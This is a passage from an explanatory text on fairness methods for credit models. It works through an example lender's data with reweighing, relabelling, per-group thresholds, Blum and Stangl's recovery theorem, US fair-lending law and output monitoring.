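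Relabelling addresses prejudice in the labels, and it assumes that the prejudice affected the borderline cases. One of Kamiran and Calders' examples is an employment bureau whose files record whether a company decided to hire each candidate. A woman who narrowly missed a job may well have missed it because of her sex. The label in a loan file usually records whether the borrower repaid. If the lender had overcharged B's borrowers, it would be to blame for some of their defaults, but nothing in the files identifies which ones. It's also hard to see how labelling as defaulters 160 people who repaid could correct anything.

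### Reweighing the example lender's files

Reweighing reaches the same balance without altering a label. It gives each loan a weight that depends only on the borrower's group and the result:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of files a combination would make up if group and result were unrelated, and the bottom is the share it actually makes up. Group A makes up 80% of the files and borrowers repaid 88% of all loans, so if the two were unrelated, A's repaid loans would be 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of the files. They are actually 72%, so each one gets a weight of 0.704 / 0.72 = 0.978.

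| | Loans | Share if unconnected | Actual share | Weight | Loans after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 7,200 | 70.4% | 72% | 0.978 | 7,040 |
| A, defaulted | 800 | 9.6% | 8% | 1.2 | 960 |
| B, repaid | 1,600 | 17.6% | 16% | 1.1 | 1,760 |
| B, defaulted | 400 | 2.4% | 4% | 0.6 | 240 |

During training, the program multiplies each loan's penalty by its weight, so a default in B counts half as much as a default in A. After weighting, the share of loans repaid is 88% in both A (7,040 of 8,000) and B (1,760 of 2,000).

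Reweighting can also stop a feature from acting as a proxy for group. The lender's postcode-only model approved far more of A than of B because it scored North above South. With the new weights, both districts have a repayment rate of 88%, so everyone scores 0.88, above that model's threshold of 0.87, and the lender approves everyone. The postcode helped to predict repayment only because it was correlated with the borrower's group, and the weights have removed the correlation between group and repayment. A feature that also separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group would still help to predict repayment within those groups.

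If a training program can't use weights, the lender can resample the loans instead. It draws 7,040 loans from A's repaid loans, 960 from A's defaults and so on, repeating some loans and leaving others out. It can choose which loans to repeat or drop at random, or it can start with the borderline ones. Kamiran and Calders call the second method preferential sampling, and it relies on the same assumption as relabelling. When a decision tree used US census data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, preferential sampling cut its gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. In Kamiran and Calders' tests, preferential sampling and relabelling generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and the size of the gap than reweighing and random resampling.

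*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses "uniform resampling" to mean a different operation, repeating the records of small groups until all groups are the same size. This addresses unequal representation, assuming the repeated loans are typical of their group, but B's repayment rate would still be 80%.

### Does reweighing remove a bias?

After weighting, A and B have the same repayment rate in the files. This corrects the data only to the extent that the ten-point difference was an error, which can't be determined from the files. The formula always removes the whole difference, which amounts to making the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". If B's members really do repay less often, the model will overrate B's applicants.

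Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, work out how this changes individual scores. For a logistic regression that uses the group as a feature and has plenty of data, reweighing multiplies each person's predicted odds of repaying by the ratio of their group's two weights. In the example, B's odds are multiplied by 1.1 / 0.6 = 1.83 and A's by 0.978 / 1.2 = 0.81. An applicant from B with an 85% chance of repaying gets a score of 0.91, and an applicant from A with a 91% chance gets 0.89. A lender that breaks even at 0.9 would approve the first and refuse the second. B's scores move further than A's because A dominates the overall average, which leaves B further from it.

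Ionescu and colleagues then ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people each, in which all the labels were correct. In one set-up, a fifth of the people belonged to a group in which the event being predicted was more common (13.5% against 10%). With reweighing, a logistic regression missed 36.8% of that group's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from this group's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so someone checking only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

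The simulations were designed for medicine, where the event is an illness. If the event is loan default, group B is in the same position because it is smaller and defaults more often. Reweighing would get more of B's applicants approved, both those who would repay and those who would default. Ionescu and colleagues add that when records undercount a group's true cases, reweighing may correct a harm instead of causing one, but their simulations didn't test that.

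Reweighing can also be defended when the data are accurate. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with the payments after a job loss. If family support differs between ethnic groups, using ethnicity as a stand-in would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would still be unlawful discrimination. A bank that reweighs for this reason gives up accuracy to comply with the law. They calculate that a perfect predictor, if required to approve both groups at the same rate without changing the total number of approvals, would lose accuracy equal to twice the product of the groups' shares and the gap between their approval rates. Here that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 3.2%, or 320 wrong decisions per 10,000 loans, which is also the number of labels that relabelling reverses.

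### Rewriting the features

Deleting the protected characteristic is the simplest change a lender can make to the features, but its effect varies a lot between datasets. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the characteristic. Deleting it reduced the gap between groups only from 11.1 to 9.3 percentage points on a German credit dataset, and didn't reduce it at all on US census data. On Dutch census data, the gap roughly halved, from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

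Feature repair tries to keep a proxy's useful information while removing what a model could learn from it about a person's group. *IFFair* (2025) describes Feldman and colleagues' method as equalising each feature's distribution across groups. The lender ranks people within their own group, then gives people at the same rank in different groups the same value, which keeps the order within each group. If the median income is £30,000 in group A and £24,000 in group B, the person in the middle of each group might get a repaired income of £27,000.

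The method assumes that people at the same rank in their groups are equally good risks. That may be reasonable for a test biased against one group, but it is doubtful for income, since the borrower has to repay the loan from the real £24,000. The lender also needs to know each new applicant's group to repair the applicant's features. Because the method repairs features one at a time, a combination of repaired features can still reveal the group.

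Learned fair representations replace all the features at once. A program converts each record into a new set of numbers, which it chooses to make a total like this one as small as possible:

$$\text{prediction error}+a\times\text{information lost}+b\times\text{information about the group}$$

The lender sets $a$ and $b$. A large $b$ hides the group better but can also hide facts that matter for repayment. The method is another attempt to weaken proxies, and it assumes that the features' information about repayment can be separated from their information about the group. That isn't possible if missed payments are a strong sign of both. The new numbers also have no everyday meaning, so it would be hard to tell a refused applicant which facts counted against them.

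Lenders don't have to program these methods themselves. AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, includes reweighing and a method that changes features and labels together. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighing from yes-or-no labels to outcomes that are amounts, which for a lender could be the sum lost on each loan.

### Newer methods, and what people use

The reweighing formula uses only the data, so it can't account for how a particular model will respond to the weights. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) searched for the weights instead. Their program starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a model with each, keeps the sets that best combine accuracy and fairness, and mixes and alters them for 50 generations. They compared the evolved weights with formula weights and equal weights on eleven datasets, splitting each dataset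 20 different ways. Every model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

When fairness meant equal approval rates and performance meant accuracy, the evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs than both alternatives on ten of the eleven datasets. When fairness meant similar rates of wrongly refusing good cases, they did so on only two. With a different measure of performance, they did so on seven datasets under the first definition of fairness and five under the second. On the one credit dataset, which has 1,000 records, the evolved weights did better than both alternatives only when fairness meant equal approval rates. Weights from the standard formula, which is widely used, did not differ significantly from equal weights under either definition.

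Saini and colleagues warn that approval rates can be made more equal by making outcomes worse. In their toy example, a model approves three of the four people in one group and nobody in the other. After reweighing, it approves only one of the four and still nobody in the other group. The gap in approval rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays the same, but a good applicant loses approval and nobody gains it.

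Xiao and colleagues propose correlation tuning, which changes the recorded group but not the labels or ordinary features. It marks a random selection of the favoured group's good records as belonging to the other group, until group and label are no longer correlated. The example lender would have to move 1,333 of A's repaid loans into B. Both groups would then have a recorded repayment rate of 88%, but two in five of the records marked B would describe members of A.

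On their ten tasks, this version cut the gap in approval rates by 57% on average and the equal opportunity gap by 41%, with little loss of accuracy. A second version, which searches for the best number of records to change, cut the gaps by 47% and 51%. The best rival method they tested, which corrects decisions after training, cut them by 51% and 42%. These results come from models that use the protected characteristic as a feature. Correlation tuning changes only that column, so it would have no effect for a lender that leaves the column out of its model.

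Few software projects use the newer methods. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. Only 60 addressed a real task, such as credit approval, and the rest were mostly exercises and tutorials. Among the methods that the real-world projects used to reduce bias, 44.8% were applied during training, 37.9% changed the data and 17.2% were applied after training. Resampling and reweighing accounted for 20.7% of all uses, and changes to the features for 17.2%, including 6.9% for learned fair representations. No project in this group used relabelling. The percentages are consistent with only 29 uses in total, so two or three more projects could change them noticeably, and public code may not reflect what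 banks do.

### The case for acting on data, and the case against

The practical argument for these methods is that they work with any kind of model. Xiao and colleagues point out that some ways of correcting decisions need a model that outputs probabilities, or a second model that runs alongside the first, whereas a lender that changes its data beforehand can train and run its model as before. These methods do need a table with a column recording each person's group, which the text used to train a language model doesn't have. Their effect can also vary between models. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' set-ups, a decision tree missed almost the same share of cases in both groups before reweighing, but afterwards the shares differed by 4.3 percentage points.

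People also argue that changing the data addresses the cause of the bias, so every later model benefits. This is true of collecting missing records and correcting wrong ones, but much less true of reweighing and relabelling, which change the proportions in the files without changing what produced them. The next batch of loans can therefore show the same gap.

Ferrara objects that altering data can destroy legitimate patterns that help prediction, and that these methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy the model will lose. The reply is that some of the loss is intended, as with the bank that stops using ethnicity to guess at family support. Some of the measured loss may also not be real. Ionescu and colleagues note that if the labels record past discrimination, a fairer model will disagree with them, and a test against those labels will count each disagreement as an error.

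A more serious problem is that balanced data don't guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose groups A and B both have an average score of 0.88 after reweighing, and a lender sets its threshold at 0.9. If thin credit files leave everyone in B at the average, the lender will approve nobody in B but will still approve A's safer members. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, reweighing only about halved the gap in positive predictions. The lender can check the model's decisions and adjust the weights until the gap is small enough, which is roughly the method behind evolved weights, but then it is using output assessment to decide how to treat its data. Moving the thresholds changes the decisions directly, and it did at least as well as the other methods in a large comparison by Cruz and Hardt.

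The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the true labels. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the recorded labels, even though those might be biased, because any alternative would have meant guessing whose labels were wrong. Their tests can therefore show how much a method narrows a gap and how much it reduces agreement with the old records, but not whether it brings the data closer to the truth. A lender can find out some of this by checking a sample of B's defaults against payment records. If many are mistakes, it should correct them and recalculate the gap before reweighing, since the formula would otherwise make up for the same errors twice.

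## Correcting a model's decisions after training

A lender can also leave its training data alone and correct the model's outputs instead. By assessing outputs, the example lender can find that it approved 60 too few of B's applicants to reach an approval ratio of 0.8. To correct its decisions, it also needs a way to choose which 60 to approve.

Most methods for correcting a lending model's decisions after training change the score an applicant needs to get a loan. To set the new thresholds, the lender needs to know each past borrower's demographic group and whether they repaid. It also needs to know each new applicant's group to apply the thresholds.

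### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose the example lender buys a new model and scores its 10,000 past borrowers, whose results it already knows.

| Score | A: repaid | A: defaulted | B: repaid | B: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5,400 | 300 | 480 | 40 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,350 | 200 | 720 | 160 |
| Below 0.8 | 450 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Total | 7,200 | 800 | 1,600 | 400 |

The lender earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £900 on each default, so it breaks even when an applicant has a 0.9 probability of repaying. If it used that threshold for everyone, it would approve 75% of the applicants in group A who would repay, but only 30% of those in group B. Equal opportunity requires these two rates to be the same, and they would differ by 45 percentage points.

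Hardt and colleagues close such a gap in four steps:

1. For each group, work out what share of repayers and what share of defaulters every possible threshold would approve.
2. Choose a target share of repayers, such as 75%.
3. Find the threshold in each group that approves that share. Here it is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, because 1,200 of B's 1,600 repayers score above 0.8.
4. Calculate the profit, repeat with other targets, and keep the most profitable one.

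If the lender can only use the two cut-offs in the table, 75% is the best target. Its profit falls from £282,000 to £210,000. This drop comes entirely from lending to the 880 members of B who score between 0.8 and 0.9. Of these, 720 repay their loans and 160 are left with debts they can't repay.

Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear this cost. Scores often predict less accurately for a minority, and this uncertainty leads a lender with a single threshold to refuse good borrowers from that group. Separate thresholds shift the burden to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better information. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise using their method only when a firm can no longer improve its data or features.

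"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. It assumed that a lender would profit from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of avoiding serious default. It then compared the lender's profit under each rule with the most the lender could earn by setting each group's threshold for profit alone.

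| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people when everyone faced the same threshold. Equal approval rates reversed this difference. The percentages would vary between lenders, partly because "default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

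The method does not account for why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases with identical scores, groups and results. In one, the score relies on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which directly determines who can repay. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but the method corrects both the same way.

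### Equalised odds and random decisions

With thresholds of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, the lender approves 37.5% of A's defaulters and 50% of B's. Equalised odds requires these shares to match as well, and no pair of thresholds in the table achieves that without refusing or approving everyone.

Hardt and colleagues solve the problem by making some decisions at random. For example, the lender could lower A's threshold to 0.8 and randomly refuse a fifth of the people above it. It would then approve 75% of A's repayers and 50% of A's defaulters, as in B, and make a profit of £120,000. The most profitable way to meet equalised odds with these cut-offs earns about £146,000, but it approves only 43% of repayers in each group.

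The example shows why equalised odds sacrifices more accuracy than equal opportunity. A lender can't make its decisions about any group more accurate than its scores allow, so it has to lower its accuracy for the other groups to match the group its scores predict worst. In the American credit data, this made loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers of every race. A lender would also struggle to explain to someone with a score of 0.95 that it had refused them at random.

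### Changing only the borderline decisions

Reject-option classification, which Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed in 2012, changes decisions only where the model is least certain. A lender using this method draws a band around its approval threshold, say from 0.87 to 0.93. It approves everyone in the disadvantaged group whose score falls within the band and refuses everyone in the favoured group whose score does. It follows the model for everyone else.

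Like relabelling, the method assumes that unfairness mostly affects borderline cases. It is a simple form of group-specific thresholds, which in this example are 0.87 for B and 0.93 for A. The lender chooses only the width of the band, and can widen it until the gap between the groups is small enough. But the method always takes approvals away from A, whereas Hardt and colleagues' method can leave A's threshold unchanged.

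Researchers also use "reject option" for a model that passes uncertain cases to a person. The person then makes the decision and may approve or refuse any of these cases.

### Adding a fairness condition during training

A lender can also intervene between the data and the decisions, by making the training program keep the gap between groups small while it searches for an accurate model. In its simplest form, the program minimises

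$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{gap between the groups}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. One common method, exponentiated gradient, trains the model many times. After each round, it gives more weight to the groups and results for which the model still breaks the condition. Reweighing fixes its weights before training, so it can't respond to the model's decisions in this way. The drawback is that the lender has to train again if it changes its mind about how large a gap to allow.

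### A comparison of 11,000 models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained and evaluated 11,000 models to test the common assumption among researchers that such methods do better than simply moving thresholds.

Cruz and Hardt used six datasets, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each. Five came from a US census survey and were used to predict people's income, commuting time, health insurance, house moves and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these five tasks once with four racial groups and once with two, which made ten scenarios. The eleventh used a health survey to predict heavy use of medical services.

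In each scenario they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. Four methods had no fairness step: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. The other 16 combined these with five fairness methods. Two of the fairness methods, learned fair representations and one that removes the correlation between the protected characteristic and the other features, change the data. The other three, including exponentiated gradient, add a fairness condition to training.

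Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually required threshold correction to close the gap between groups completely, but let rival methods leave some of it open. They also compared methods that started from different models, so a method could win because its underlying scores were better, not because it was better at reducing unfairness.

"Unprocessing" deals with the second mistake. Suppose one model is 79% accurate with a gap of 2 percentage points, and another is 81% accurate with a gap of 15, so neither is clearly better. To unprocess the fairer model, one keeps its scores but resets its thresholds to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 80%, the other model has the better scores. One can then move the other model's thresholds until its gap is also 2 points, and compare its accuracy with the fairer model's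 original 79%.

Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models in each scenario and picked the most accurate one. They then found its best thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with every other model on held-back data. In all eleven scenarios, that model with its adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

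The two fairness methods that change the data gave poor combinations of accuracy and fairness, and the learned fair representations method reached small gaps only by losing much accuracy. Exponentiated gradient did much better, but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model, whereas finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds. Cruz and Hardt also worked out how to allow a small gap when correcting for equalised odds. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

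On three of the five census tasks with four groups, though, the model with the best scores had used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped. Still, the comparison shows that a lender doesn't need such a method to get a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness. This agrees with a theorem Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016, that if a model's scores are nearly as accurate as the data allow, moving its thresholds is nearly the best way to achieve equalised odds. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do worse, but none appeared among the 11,000 models.

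The study has several limits for a lender. It used only tabular data, so it gives no evidence about text or images, and none of its tasks was lending. Cruz and Hardt left out a well-known German credit dataset because it has only 1,000 records, dates from the 1970s and contains coding errors. They tested only two methods that change the data, and neither was reweighing or relabelling. They measured fairness by equalised odds, so a lender that wants equal approval rates can't assume the same ranking.

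Other tests are less favourable to correction. Xiao and colleagues found that correlation tuning narrowed some gaps more than correction did. Cruz and Hardt measured which method is more accurate when the remaining gap is the same, but the methods Xiao and colleagues tested can't be compared this way using their averages. Kozodoi and colleagues reported that correction reduced accuracy in credit scoring, though some of that loss may come from requiring it to close the gap completely.

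Cruz and Hardt also treated the recorded labels as true. If past prejudice had shaped the labels, a model that reproduced it would have counted as accurate.

### Can biased data lead to the right decisions?

When labels are biased or missing, a lender has to check its fairness condition on the same faulty records. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that such a check can sometimes still lead to the right decisions.

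They start from a best rule for each group, meaning the most accurate way to separate good applicants from bad ones using the available features. Even this rule makes mistakes, because the features don't fully determine who repays. Each person's true result departs from the rule with probability $\eta$. Group A's records are accurate, but bias damages B's in two ways:

- Under-representation: each of B's repayers stays in the data with probability $\beta_{POS}$, and each of B's defaulters with probability $\beta_{NEG}$.
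- Labelling bias: the data then record each remaining repayer in B as a defaulter with probability $\nu$.

Let $r$ be B's share of the population. Suppose a learner looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the damaged data, but considers only rules that satisfy equal opportunity on those data. Blum and Stangl prove that, with enough data, it will find the best rule if both of these inequalities hold:

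$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_{NEG}\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG}-\eta\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

The learner does better on the damaged data by refusing everyone in both groups if the left side of the first inequality is negative, and by approving everyone if the left side of the second is negative. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below a third, both inequalities hold for any amount of damage short of losing or mislabelling all of B's repayers.

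The theorem also assumes that the best rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each. These two assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates, so any difference in the recorded rates comes from the damage to the data.

### Why equal opportunity works here

In Blum and Stangl's example, the best rule approves half of group B, a third of true outcomes differ from what the rule predicts, and only a third of the people in B who repay stay in the data. The numbers below assume that B has 1,800 people.

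| Group B | True repayers | True defaulters | Repayers left in data | Defaulters left in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule approves | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Best rule refuses | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Both kinds of mistake count equally in this example. On the damaged data, the best rule makes 400 mistakes in B, because it approves 300 defaulters and refuses 100 repayers. Refusing everyone in B makes only 300 mistakes, so a learner without a fairness condition does that.

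Group A has 7,200 people, all with undamaged records. The best rule approves 2,400 of A's 3,600 repayers, or two-thirds. In B's damaged records it approves 200 of 300 repayers, also two-thirds, because the missing repayers disappeared at random. The best rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity even on the damaged data.

Refusing all of B would break the condition unless the learner also refused all of A's repayers. Refusing everyone in both groups makes 3,900 mistakes on the damaged data, while the best rule makes 2,800. Under the condition, refusing all of the smaller group would therefore add too many mistakes on the larger group's accurate records.

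Demographic parity, by contrast, requires equal approval rates. The best rule approves half of A but only 500 of B's 1,200 remaining records, or 42%, so the learner can't choose it. The learner can comply with the least loss of accuracy by approving another 100 of B's records, all of them people the best rule would refuse.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) give conditions under which they say demographic parity does recover the best rule. Those conditions hold in a case Blum and Stangl offer as a counterexample, so the two papers seem to apply demographic parity differently. Blum and Stangl's arithmetic is right if a lender checks approval rates on the damaged records.

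Moving a threshold can restore the best rule, just as training with an equal opportunity condition does. With damaged data, the people in B whom the best rule approves score 0.40 (200 of 500), and the others score 0.14 (100 of 700). A threshold of 0.5 refuses everyone in B, but any threshold for B between 0.14 and 0.40 restores the best rule. Sharma and Deshpande show that these kinds of damage change B's scores without changing their order, so a new threshold can undo the harm. They also extend the result to more realistic data, provided the model may leave uncertain cases undecided.

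Equalised odds can recover the best rule when B's repayers are missing, but not when they are mislabelled. Reweighing B's records to match A's repayment rate works for either fault alone, but can fail when both occur. For example, suppose a quarter of each group truly repays. If the data omit two-thirds of B's defaulters and then mislabel half of B's repayers, a quarter of B's remaining records are still labelled as repaid. This already matches A's rate, so reweighing changes nothing, although half of B's repayers have the wrong label.

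### Where the theorem breaks down

The theorem assumes unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to test how much data a lender would need in practice. A fifth of the simulated people belonged to the minority, and 40% of true labels differed from the best rule's predictions. The researchers deleted varying shares of the minority's good outcomes and trained a simple logistic regression with an equalised odds condition.

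On average, the model agreed with the best rule on 84% of new cases with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000, and 98% with 30,000. When there were few records or the damage was mild, the condition could move the model further from the best rule. With 3,000 records and no more than a fifth of the minority's good outcomes missing, a model without any condition came closer to the best rule.

Unequal base rates caused much bigger failures. When the best rule approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the model with the fairness condition agreed with it on only 42% of minority cases, which is worse than tossing a coin. For the example lender, an equal opportunity condition may therefore improve decisions if damage to B's records created the ten-point difference in repayment rates, but make them less accurate if the difference is real.

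Akpinar and colleagues also tried correcting thresholds after training. Under the theorem's assumptions, this worked about as well as adding the condition during training. But when they blanked out one feature in the minority's records, training with the condition came closer to the best rule. Cruz and Hardt's ranking of methods may therefore change when the methods are judged against the true labels instead of the recorded ones.

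### When past refusals hide applicants

Blum and Stangl assume that B's repayers are missing from the data at random. In lending, they are missing because lenders refused them, and lenders refuse people with low scores more often. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that this selective refusal can make a correction harm the group it is supposed to help.

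Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants who would repay, half with a score of 0.95 and half with 0.85. In the past, the lender approved all 1,000 in A. In B, it approved all 500 with the higher score but only 100 with the lower one. A new threshold of 0.9 would approve half of the applicants who would repay in each group, so it would satisfy equal opportunity.

The lender would reach a different conclusion from its records, because they contain only the people it approved. Among the repayers in the records, 50% of A's and 83% of B's (500 of 600) meet the new threshold, so it appears to favour B. To equalise the shares, the lender might approve only 300 of B's 500 high scorers. Both shares would then be 50% in the records, but among all applicants who would repay, the lender would approve 50% in A and only 30% in B.

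Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". If a lender approved weaker-looking applicants from group A but not from group B, B's good borrowers look unusually strong in its records. Thresholds set from those records are too strict for B. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this happened for every corrected rule that approved between 58% and 95% of the recorded repayers.

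A lender can't always guess which group a corrected rule will disadvantage. Kallus and Zhou took records of approved credit card applicants and removed the 10% with the lowest incomes, to imitate a stricter lender. Many corrected rules then disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependant, the rules disadvantaged older people.

In their largest real example, they trained a model on New York police records to predict which people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were innocent, and corrected it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they used census data to estimate the effect on the city's whole population, the share was still 11% for White people, but 14–15% for Black people and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each racial group and police precinct, the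 people officers stopped resembled everyone else in the recorded details.

Correction would work as intended in one case, where past approval depended only on a person's group. If the lender had refused half of B by lot, for example, the records would still show the right share of good borrowers at each score. This also explains why Blum and Stangl reach a more hopeful result, because in their model a repayer's chance of disappearing from the data doesn't depend on their features.

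Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to weight the records before setting the thresholds. In the example, the lender approved one in five of B's good applicants with a score of 0.85, so it would count each approved applicant five times and recover the true total of 500. It doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, but it must have kept their applications. The weights are right only if past approval depended on nothing outside the recorded features, a condition that also limits other corrections for selection bias.

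### The legal obstacle in the United States

Even when separate thresholds for each group work mathematically, a US lender usually can't use them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. If a lender requires a score of 0.9 from members of group A and 0.8 from members of group B, two applicants who score 0.85 are treated differently because of their group, even if the lender's aim is to make its results fairer. The ban is in the Act itself, so the 2026 change to the federal rules implementing the Act could not remove the ban. The Act allows certain special credit programmes for disadvantaged people, but this exception does not cover separate thresholds in ordinary lending.

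Reject-option classification has the same problem, because it treats people in the band differently according to their group. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds has it too, since each group has its own thresholds and its own probabilities in the lottery. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules have generally stopped lenders from asking applicants about race, so many lenders also lack the information these methods need.

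A lender can still move a single threshold for everyone. If the example lender lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8, it would approve 94% of A's repayers and 75% of B's. The gap would shrink from 45 percentage points to 19, but profit would fall by £117,000. Separate thresholds would close the gap entirely and reduce profit by £72,000.

Cruz and Hardt found that moving thresholds by group was at least as good as any other method, but because of the law, a US lender may have to choose among the others. A lender can train a model under a fairness condition that uses each person's group, and the model can then score new applicants without using their group. This avoids openly different thresholds, but the model may still favour one group through proxies, and it is less clear whether that counts as different treatment.

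Better records on B would avoid this difficulty. In the example, 720 repayers and 160 defaulters in B have scores between 0.8 and 0.9 because the model can't tell them apart. If new information, such as a history of rent payments, raised the repayers' scores above 0.9 and left the defaulters' scores below it, the lender could approve all 720 repayers at the same threshold as for A. It would then earn £72,000 more than before, instead of £72,000 less.

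## Assessing outputs while a model is in use

A model that treats groups acceptably at release may later stop doing so. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes a credit model that passes a fairness test at launch. Six months later, the lender has retrained it or begun to serve a different mix of regions. The model's overall accuracy, which managers watch, has not changed. But the gap in approval rates between groups is now so wide that the lender would never have released the model with it, and nobody notices because nobody is measuring the gap.

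### A monitoring cycle

Firms organise monitoring in different ways, but a full cycle for the example lender could have eight steps:

1. Compliance staff choose which groups to compare and which measures to use, such as the approval ratio now and repayment rates once the loans have run for a year.
2. A risk committee sets limits before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise people may be tempted to pick a limit that the model happens to meet.
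3. The developers test the model on past applications that they kept out of its training data, and a separate validation team repeats the test before release.
4. Once the model is in use, data staff keep every decision or a random sample, including refusals. They store the inputs, the score, the model's version and any change a loan officer made.
5. The validation team tests these decisions at fixed intervals, and again whenever someone changes the model.
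6. If a result crosses a limit, the validators look for the cause. It could be chance, faulty incoming data, a new mix of applicants, a change to the model, or loan officers overruling it.
7. The manager responsible for the model adjusts its threshold, retrains it or withdraws it, and the validators check whether that worked.
8. Everyone involved records what they found, what they decided and why, so that auditors or a regulator can check it later.

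Independence matters because the people who built a model have reasons to explain away a bad result. Withdrawing the model would waste months of their work and might cost the lender money. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank supervisors recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. A regulator can add an outside check. Under terms the CFPB set for the online lender Upstart in 2020, the company had to tell the bureau about significant changes to its model before making them, test the model by group at intervals, and send the bureau the results.

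A correction isn't always the right response to an alarm. Narla adjusted thresholds by group on models from several fields, including lending. This narrowed the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. Four cases are too few to support a rule, but they suggest that a lender that tries to correct every small gap could widen some of them.

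### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit for the approval ratio is the 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against job discrimination and treats a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as evidence of adverse impact. The example lender's ratio is 0.75, so it fails the rule.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a lender broke the law. As Narla points out, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt the four-fifths rule, so lenders use it only as a signal to look further. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report from the law firm's three years of testing the model, uses a stricter limit of 0.90. The firm said in 2021 that many financial institutions use this figure internally. It thought a strict limit made sense for an automated model because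 developers can predict how changing the model will affect its decisions much better than an employer can predict the effect of a new hiring test.

The ratio is also a lenient test when a lender approves nearly everyone. A lender that approved 98% of A and 90% of B would have a ratio of 0.92 and pass at either limit, even though it refused B's applicants five times as often as A's.

### Practical size and statistical significance

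A low ratio can result from chance. Statistical significance measures how easily chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one the lender observed, but a statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter in practice.

| Applications | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from each group | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | Easily |
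| 1 million from each group | 60% | 59.7% | 0.995 | Hardly |
| 8,000 from A, 2,000 from B | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | Hardly |

The bottom row shows the example lender. Its gap is about 12 times as large as the typical random variation for groups of that size. Allowing for chance, its true ratio is probably between 0.71 and 0.79. That whole range is below 0.8, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

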